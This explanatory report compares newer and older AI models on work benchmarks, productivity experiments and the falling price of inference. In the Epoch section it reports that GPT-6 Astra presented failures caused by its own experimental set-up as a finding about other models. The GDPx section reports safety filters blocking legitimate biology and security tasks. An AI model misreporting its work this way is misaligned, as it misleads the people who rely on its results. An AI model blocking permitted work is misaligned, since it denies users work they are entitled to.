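METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much ordinary work. In software, for example, human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research. Their reasons were poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passes the tests on 80% of such problems would produce acceptable code for only about 40%.

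The rejections weaken any claim about a model's absolute ability. A newer model keeps its relative advantage if maintainers reject the same share of every model's passing work. But if that share falls with each generation, benchmark scores understate what the user of an old model is missing.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did. If so, a user loses less by using an older model for that kind of work than the table above suggests.

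The comparison also has weaknesses. The horizons that Naam criticizes are converted from ECI scores rather than measured by METR. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth are impossible at every length, even a perfect model can't reach 80%. The slow growth from June to October is harder to explain this way, but it covers only four months.

METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It says its human completion times resemble those of a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge of the project, and its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It also found models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

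METR defends the trend by pointing to similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there are of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which many businesses would find more useful, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to do so too.

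### Too few hard tasks for the newest models

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The series based on the January set ended with that model.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. It still occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

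By September, METR was relying mainly on other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and the record of earlier models, plus a few tests of its own. It described the next version, Mythos 5.2, as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". According to METR's November 2026 summary, this judgement rested mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. Such a judgement can rank two models but doesn't measure the gap between them in hours.

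Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

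The January set therefore no longer gives usable upper limits for the best models. The November tasks extend the range, but their human times are estimates, as were most of those for earlier long tasks. Better measurements will take a lot of work. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* notes that researchers spent several years of combined work on the existing human times, which are still incomplete, and expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length.

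Very long tasks may also be the wrong thing to measure. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or models could solve them in parallel. Most software projects that take months can also be split up, though less cleanly. An AI that reliably completes two-week pieces might make steady progress on a project of any size, and its horizon in hours would then mean little.

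### A forecast that lasted three weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published predictions on 14 January 2026. The best model at the time was Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a faster recent pace and predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

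In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That was already half the figure predicted for the end of the year, with more than ten months left. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast "much too conservative". Of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

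Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The increase in estimated time horizon between them should have taken five months at a doubling time of 131 days, or seven and a half months at 196 days. Some of the increase may be noise, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 already extended to just over 12 hours. Cotra based her revision less on the exact estimate than on how few tasks Opus 4.6 could not do.

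The forecast also depended heavily on which trend line to extend. Extending a five-hour time horizon from late November 2025 to the end of 2026 gives about 21 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 42 hours with 131 days and 113 hours with 89 days. All three rates come from METR's January revision, which appeared two weeks after the forecast. This range is too wide for a company to set a purchase date by. A manager who used the 196-day trend would have predicted that models would reach eight hours in early April, two months after Opus 4.6 did. A trend line can help a company decide how often to budget for tests of new models, but the company has to time the tests to the releases.

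### Will the faster pace last?

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. They attribute the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a model's training computation, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the overall supply of computing power.

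The data from 2026 so far do not show a slowdown. Opus 4.6 was above the trend in February, and in June METR judged Mythos 5 roughly on it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI assistance with research probably caused much of the speedup but found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

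AI assistance could also keep progress fast after reinforcement learning stops growing so quickly. The argument for a slowdown omits this possibility, but it allows for the slowdown to come as late as 2027, so the 2026 results are evidence against it but don't settle the question. Even a full return to a seven-month doubling time would only moderately reduce the disadvantage of using an older model. A frontier model would then fall behind by a factor of two in seven months instead of a little over four.

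## Professional work done with successive models

The benchmarks behind the ECI and the time horizon mostly test a model working alone. In an office, a person usually writes the request, reads the answer and corrects it, and a newer model speeds up only part of that. Researchers can measure how much a newer model helps at work by giving comparable people the same job but models of different ages.

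### Translators, consultants and analysts

The economist Ali Merali has run two experiments of this kind. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators translated short business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Some worked unaided and the rest used one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded the results, and high grades earned a bonus. Each text took an average of ten minutes without AI and just under seven with it. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

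Newer models are generally trained with more compute. Merali later estimated that training compute was growing about sixfold a year. At that rate, the extra compute would cut the time a translator needs by roughly 10% each year, not counting any improvement in training methods.

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) measured progress by release date instead. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report on a planned expansion, evaluating contracts with suppliers or making presentation slides. Merali again randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 models or to none. Each task took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if graders with at least five years' experience in the field gave the work 5 or more out of 7.

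Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. A consultant with a six-month-old model would take about 4% longer than a colleague with the newest one, or one extra minute on a 26-minute task. Time fell by 10.7% a year on analysis and writing tasks, and by 4.8% a year on tasks that required other tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Merali could not distinguish the 4.8% decline from zero.

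Even 8% may overstate the effect of a model's age. Merali measured release dates in months since November 2022 and assigned zero months to the people without AI. The trend therefore mixes the benefit of a newer model with the large benefit of having any model at all. Participants with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute than those without. The result for tool tasks probably understates the effect of a model's age, because participants had only a text chat and had to do by hand the clicking and copying that an agent now does.

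Using a newer model also did not improve the quality of participants' analysis and writing. People working alone averaged a grade of 3.5, and people with AI averaged about 4.3, whether their model was weak or strong. The models' unedited answers, however, improved steadily with training compute, from below 4 for the weakest model to above 6 for the best. Participants improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.

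Merali concludes that users bring the quality of the work closer to their own level. That is puzzling, because anyone who had submitted the best model's answer unchanged would probably have doubled their pay. Either participants failed to recognize good work, or they got poorer answers from the models than Merali did. In both cases, a company that upgrades its model without changing how its staff use it may get faster reports but not better ones. The translators' grades did rise with stronger models, though, so this effect doesn't apply to every kind of work.

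### Finished work compared with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, evaluates models' finished work products without involving a user. Its tasks come from the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, across 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experts compare a model's product with a human professional's for each task, without knowing which is which.

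By October 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of the professionals' work, and their results had improved roughly linearly over time. With linear improvement, each month of delay in upgrading puts a user the same number of percentage points further behind. If the rate were two points a month, for instance, a model six months behind the newest would win 12 fewer comparisons in every 100. The trend must eventually flatten, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

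Users who can't switch to a newer model can recover part of the loss in other ways. Scores also rose when Patwardhan and colleagues had a model reason for longer, described the task more fully or improved the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks and an automatic grader, so a company can compare its current model with a newer one on tasks from its employees' occupations.

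GDPval measures the quality of a product but not whether a client would pay for it. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies that stricter standard to 240 freelance projects in fields such as web development. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The rates below come from Human Progress, a website that reproduces a later announcement by the benchmark's makers. The last column is the inverse of the rate.

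| Model | Automation rate | Projects to check per acceptable one |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 6 |

If checking each project takes half an hour, finding one usable result would take 12 hours with Opus 4.6 and about three hours with Fable 5, which came out four months later and still fails about five projects in six. For many projects, 12 hours of checking is more work than doing the job, but three hours might be worthwhile.

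Part of the improvement comes from better scaffolding, which the benchmark's makers used for the three newest models. The fairest comparison is therefore between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, where the rate still doubles.

Newer results come from GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. When the research firm SemiAnalysis released it on 1 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. A customer still using the model that led at launch was by then about 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

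The model that ranks first overall can be a poor choice for a particular job. Kan and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. They also note that safety filters sometimes block Astra and Fable 5.2 from attempting tasks in biology and computer security, which lowers their scores. A biologist who upgrades could find that the filters block work the old model did.

Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, since AI has most of its effect in a few of them. They left government and real estate out of GDPx because they want to track the strongest models. That makes GDPx a good test of frontier models but a poor guide to how much an ordinary office loses by using an outdated one. GDPval's broader mix of fields is probably a better guide to that loss.

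### Software developers with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI might not help comes from a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, which are now several generations old.

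METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data "an unreliable signal" of how much AI helps.

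The trial had become harder to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours instead of 20.

Choices like that can hide most of the benefit. A developer might have eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of almost half. If the developer submitted only the eight small tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

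Timing the work had also become difficult. Developers often did something else while an agent ran, and some were unsure how many hours to report. Some also said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI, so the times did not always refer to the same finished work. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

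The alternatives METR listed in February included experiments in which everyone does the same fixed task. Its pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, published in November, used that design. METR randomly assigned people to one of the two models and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model run faster. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. The experiment also compares how well people do with each model, which is what a user of an older version wants to know.

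Fable 5 cut the time needed to reach the same result by about 45%, although it is only four months newer. At Merali's rate of 8% a year, four months would save less than 3%. But the two studies tested very different work. Merali's participants spent half an hour with a chat window on tasks that need human judgement, while METR's spent a day on a programming problem where each attempt has a clear measure of success, which suits an agent well. The pilot covers only one such task, so a saving of 45% is probably closer to the top of the range than to the middle.

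Results on ordinary computer work also suggest that agents have improved faster than Merali's figure for tool tasks implies. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models use a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored somewhat lower, at 65.7%, but took almost twice as long, at about 75 minutes. The times are OpenAI's own simulations of how long the models run, and the extra half-hour may not matter to users who can do other work in the meantime.

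### What Epoch's staff could hand over

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. When the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February, AI failed every task. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, each had one attempt per task and no human help.

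In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so this doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected any of these results, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

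Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the report might have believed this, and checking it would have required going back to the experiment's set-up. Fable 5.1's weakness in design was easier to see, because its chart was so crowded with information that the point was no longer clear.

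The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that depends on judgement. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks. The pattern resembles the failures on the Remote Labor Index. A commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues notes that 45.6% of those failures were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5, which OpenAI is shutting down this month, produced acceptable work on 1.7% of the index's projects.

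In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong again found that no model met the standard. An Epoch employee who upgraded within days of the release and a colleague who stayed on Fable 5.1 both still had to check and correct everything. The newer model may have left fewer corrections to make, but neither model could take over a task completely.

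One task had already reached that point by October. Fable 5.1 could usually draw an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from its test and now partly automates it in daily work. For such a task, upgrading saves a few corrections as long as every version needs supervision. Once a new version can work without it, anyone still using an older one is doing work that others have stopped doing.

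### Forecasters and bots

In forecasting, no user edits the output and predictions are scored against real events, so all of a model's improvement should show up in the result. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots predict events in the following months, and compares the best bots with professional forecasters. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

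In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question, on a scale that scores forecasters relative to one another (Wilson and Bash, *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, 2025). If the teams had been equally good, a lead that large would have occurred by chance about once in 100,000 tournaments. Most of the lead had gone by spring 2026. On questions from May to August 2026, it was 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

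The questions and the bots changed between tournaments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of newer models. Other evidence from Metaculus suggests that newer models account for much of the difference. Metaculus enters its own very simple bots, which do one internet search, run one prompt five times and combine the answers. In an earlier analysis, it found that those with the latest models had finished in the top six for four quarters in a row, often ahead of far more elaborate systems, and concluded that the model mattered more than the software around it.

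Better sources of information did not make up for an old model either. In the spring, Metaculus ran 11 bots on the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, and their scores differed by no more than chance would explain. A bot's owner therefore has more to gain from replacing the model than from tuning the rest of the bot. Small differences between strong bots mean little, however, because the ten best in the spring scored between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide.

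### When people become the limit

Benchmark gains can overstate gains at work because a faster model leaves meetings, approvals and checking as slow as before. METR (2026) gives a formula for this in a July analysis of AI researchers, who divide their time between coding and everything else:

overall speed-up = (b × g^(s−1) + 1 − b)^(1/(s−1))

Here b is the share of time spent on coding before the speedup, and g is how many times faster coding becomes. The elasticity of substitution, s, describes how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. At s = 0 it can't, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. METR does not know the right value of s for AI research and tries a range.

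The same arithmetic works for replacing an old model with a new one. Suppose that the new model makes coding 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's pilot:

| Share of time spent coding | Overall speed-up, s = 0 | Overall speed-up, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.16 |

An engineer who codes for a fifth of the week gets 10% to 16% more done, not 80%. If the mix of tasks stays the same, even a model that wrote code instantly would save that engineer only a fifth of the week. This limit may help explain why capable models have had modest effects in many offices, and it applies equally to the gain from one version to the next.

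Time saved can also exceed the value gained. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey published in May, defining value as what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. Developers in the February trial had said that they chose different tasks once they had agents. If a new model lets someone build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, the time saved overstates the value gained unless the dashboard was worth two days of work.

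The objection is strong for jobs where a person must read and approve everything, and Merali's flat grades support it. But it depends on the human part of the work staying fixed, and newer models can shrink that part too. An editor finishes sooner with a draft that has two errors than with one that has ten. Some human work disappeared altogether once Epoch no longer had to redraw most basic charts. The formula is therefore a good guide to the first weeks after an upgrade, but it becomes less accurate once a company has reorganized the work around the new model.

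### Where an old model costs most

The largest losses from running an outdated model are in long jobs that an agent does with tools, when the work is difficult but possible for the newest models. Errors accumulate over many steps, and a program or a measurement can often confirm success with little human checking. Speeding up software is a good example. Mowshowitz thinks the tasks that call for Fable 5.2 are the difficult, very complex or long ones.

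Using an outdated model makes much less difference when drafting a memo, translating a routine letter or summarizing a meeting, especially if somebody will rewrite the text anyway. It makes almost no difference for simple sorting or copying. Developers offer different models for different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

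A company also loses little by using an old model for work that no current model can do. If it needs original experiments designed to a professional standard, it would have to rely on people whether it used Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2. Such a company has more reason to test each new release than to pay for one in advance.

The loss from using an older model depends on the worker as well as the task. Merali timed every translator on a text without AI before the experiment began. Among those slower than the median, a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% among the faster ones. If that holds in other professions, a firm that gives its newest model to senior staff and leaves trainees on an old one would gain more by doing the reverse, at least for routine work.

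## The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Running an old model can waste money even when it does the job well, because newer models do the same job for less. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

### The cheapest way to reach a set score

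Roodman used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The main one is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. For each benchmark, Roodman chose a score and found the cheapest way to reach it at each date. The main threshold on GPQA Diamond was 81.25%, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Zhu explains in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) that the search covers reasoning settings and token limits as well as models, because the same model costs more when it reasons for longer.

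Suppose model X, released in January, scores 75% at 30 cents per question. Model Y scores 85% at 40 cents in April, and model Z scores 75% at 8 cents in July. The price of a 75% score is 30 cents until July and 8 cents afterwards. Model Y doesn't change this price, because X already reaches 75% for less. A model that scored 74% for a tenth of a cent wouldn't change it either. The drop from 30 cents to 8 over two quarters averages 48% a quarter, close to Roodman's figure.

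Prices fall at different rates for different subjects. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, puts the decline at 39% to 43% a quarter for games (7 to 10 times a year) and 50% to 52% for mathematics (16 to 19 times). The decline also slows over time, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score to half that rate two years later. One possible reason is that a developer can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it.

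Prices can also stay flat for a long time and then drop. TechSpot reports that the cost of a fixed score on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026. Someone using AI for that kind of mathematics could have checked prices several times before the drop and found no reason to switch models.

Roodman and Bye's most striking example is far from typical. In January 2025 a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the drop would have been about 47-fold. (They call the older model o3, but the date they give, 31 January, is the release date of the smaller o3-mini.)

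They estimate that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These are ratios between rates of exponential decline. Batteries, for example, became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, and at 13-fold a year AI would do the same in less than two years. However, the comparison uses only a few years of prices for AI and decades for the others, and the computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973. AI performance is also measured by benchmark scores, which are only a proxy for useful work, whereas a kilowatt-hour provides the same amount of energy in any year.

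### What staying put costs

After two quarterly falls of 47%, a given result costs 0.53 × 0.53, or about 28%, of its original price. A company that picked the cheapest suitable model in June and still uses it in December therefore pays about 3.6 times the lowest current price. If its monthly bill is $1,000, it could get the same results for about $280. If it had started with a model that cost twice the lowest price, it would now pay about seven times the lowest current price.

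Whether the saving justifies a switch depends on the size of the bill. If testing a replacement takes 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, the company that saves $720 a month needs more than five months to recover the $4,000. A company that spends $100,000 a month recovers it in two days.

The 3.6-fold figure depends on the old model's price staying the same, which it usually does, or nearly. Zhu found that posted prices for existing models fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. New models tended to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, so customers got more for their money only if they switched. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* likewise notes that developers of closed models tend not to change the prices of older ones.

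There are exceptions. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens at its launch in July, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI cut both prices by 80% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026), so Luna's customers saved money without doing anything. OpenAI also cut the price of the middle tier, Terra, by 20% and left Sol's unchanged.

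The calculation also assumes that the newer model does equally well on the user's own tasks. A benchmark score cannot guarantee that.

### Cost per task and price per token

Comparing price lists can be a misleading way to judge which model costs less, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Artificial Analysis measures the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agent work, coding, science and general ability. The costs and index scores below come from its article *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (29 September 2026). Astra's price comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

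| Model | Launch price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per task | Index points above GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $1.99 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.05 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.72 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 | 6 |

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship. By the end of September, Sol had become the middle tier, below Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol by five points at 64% less per task, so a customer who stayed on the older model was paying 2.8 times as much per task for weaker performance. At Roodman's average rate, the price of the older model's performance would have fallen by about 43% in those twelve weeks.

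OpenAI says that Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, performs about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. This is close to the figure of about 8% that Roodman's rate would predict.

Mid-tier models are not always good value. *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published before the July price cuts, found that for every setting of Terra, the mid-tier model, some setting of Luna or Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less.

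Token prices can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same list prices as GPT-6 Sol for new input and output, and it writes 10% to 30% more output, yet it costs 31% less per task. One reason is that OpenAI halved the price of cached input, which is text that the model has already processed and reads again. Agents use a lot of it. If each step of a job adds 5,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything at every step, a 40-step job involves about 4.1 million input tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. At $2 per million new tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, the input costs about $1.18 with GPT-6 Sol. With GPT-6.1 Sol, cached tokens cost $0.10 per million, and the total is about $0.79.

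The cost per task still leaves out failures and the people who check the work. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. DoiT, a cloud-services company, adds the cost of cleaning up wrong results that slip past automatic checks. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends that businesses also count employees' time. If someone reviews every attempt, then:

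cost per usable result = (model cost + review cost) / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose each attempt takes five minutes to review, at a cost of $5, and the older model, at $1.99 per attempt, succeeds 80% of the time. Each usable result then costs $8.74. A replacement at $0.72 per attempt with the same success rate lowers this to $7.15, a saving of only 18% although the model is 64% cheaper. If the replacement succeeds only 65% of the time, each usable result costs $8.80, slightly more than with the older model. The 3.6-fold figure is therefore most useful for jobs that run in bulk with little human checking.

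### Why bills can still rise

A customer who always buys the best model does not benefit when older levels of performance get cheaper. The cost per task of OpenAI's flagship rose by 64% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

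Longer jobs also use more tokens. In the example above, an agent that takes 80 steps instead of 40 reads almost four times as many tokens, because at every step it rereads what came before. A company that gives a newer model bigger jobs can easily spend more than before.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI progress increasingly depends on models producing longer outputs, which add to the cost of every use, whereas a developer pays for training a model only once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. They can both be right, because users who always want the newest capabilities will keep paying high prices even as older capabilities get cheaper.

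Lower prices also make new projects affordable. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, describes a project in which a model reads about ten thousand scientific papers and judges whether each one reused data from a public archive. In August 2026 this cost a little over $100. In March it would have cost several thousand dollars with a model of the same capability, and the company could have analysed only a sample. Total spending can rise as customers find more uses for the models. If the price of a task falls 3.6-fold but a customer runs five times as many, the bill rises by about 40%.

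### How far to trust the 13-fold figure

Other estimates of how fast prices fall range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. In March 2025, Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* estimated that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score. It used the price per token, so it didn't account for any increase in the number of tokens per answer. Gundlach and colleagues used the cost of running whole benchmarks and estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* found a much faster fall on WeirdML and a second programming benchmark.

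Zhu asked a different question. Instead of looking for the cheapest model that reaches a score, Zhu estimated how list prices per token changed across the whole market for models of equal capability. They fell by only about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. They did not fall at all between January and July 2026. These estimates imply very different costs for someone who has kept the same model, at the same price, for six months:

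| Estimate | Times cheaper after a year | Overpayment after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, whole market, per token | 1.7 | 1.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 | 2.2–3.2 times |
| Roodman, average | 13 | 3.6 times |
| Coding tasks | 64 | 8 times |
| Roodman, newly reached scores | 75 | 8.7 times |

Roodman's figure applies to a customer who will switch to whichever model is cheapest, while Zhu's applies to one who chooses among typical models. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than Roodman estimated. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but had the necessary token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Zhu therefore concludes that the data are insufficient to test Epoch's result.

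Benchmark-specific training may exaggerate the fall in price. A small model that has trained on the test questions, or heavily on similar ones, can match an older, larger model's score while being less capable. Zhu identified six benchmarks whose results looked consistent with leaked questions. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but roughly halved the estimated price decline under two of three statistical treatments. Zhu's scale, like the ECI, ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them.

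Prices may also be falling partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article objects. But subsidies can't explain most of a fall this large. At 13-fold a year, prices drop about 2,200-fold in three years. If prices covered all of the developers' costs at the start and only half at the end, the underlying cost would still have fallen 1,100-fold, or about tenfold a year. Over six months, a new subsidy of that size could account for half of the 3.6-fold drop. A customer benefits from the low price either way, but a company that builds a product around it risks the subsidy ending.

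The most serious doubt for an individual user is whether benchmark scores carry over to other work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna outperforms Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task almost 99% lower. But on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' own test of office work, Fable 5 beat even Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, with a rubric score of 56% against 42%. A Fable 5 customer was therefore paying nearly a hundred times as much as necessary if their work resembled Agents' Last Exam, but would have got worse results by switching to Luna if it resembled AA-Briefcase. Running both models on a few dozen of their own past tasks would help the customer find out which applied.

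## Open-weight models: how far they trail the best closed models

Only closed models have led the ECI since GPT-4, so anyone who chooses an open-weight model starts out behind the best closed one. In return, they can modify the model, run it on their own machines and keep it for as long as they like. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two to ten months, depending on the tests and the choice of open model.

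### From three months to four

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of three months and about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months and 8 points since January.

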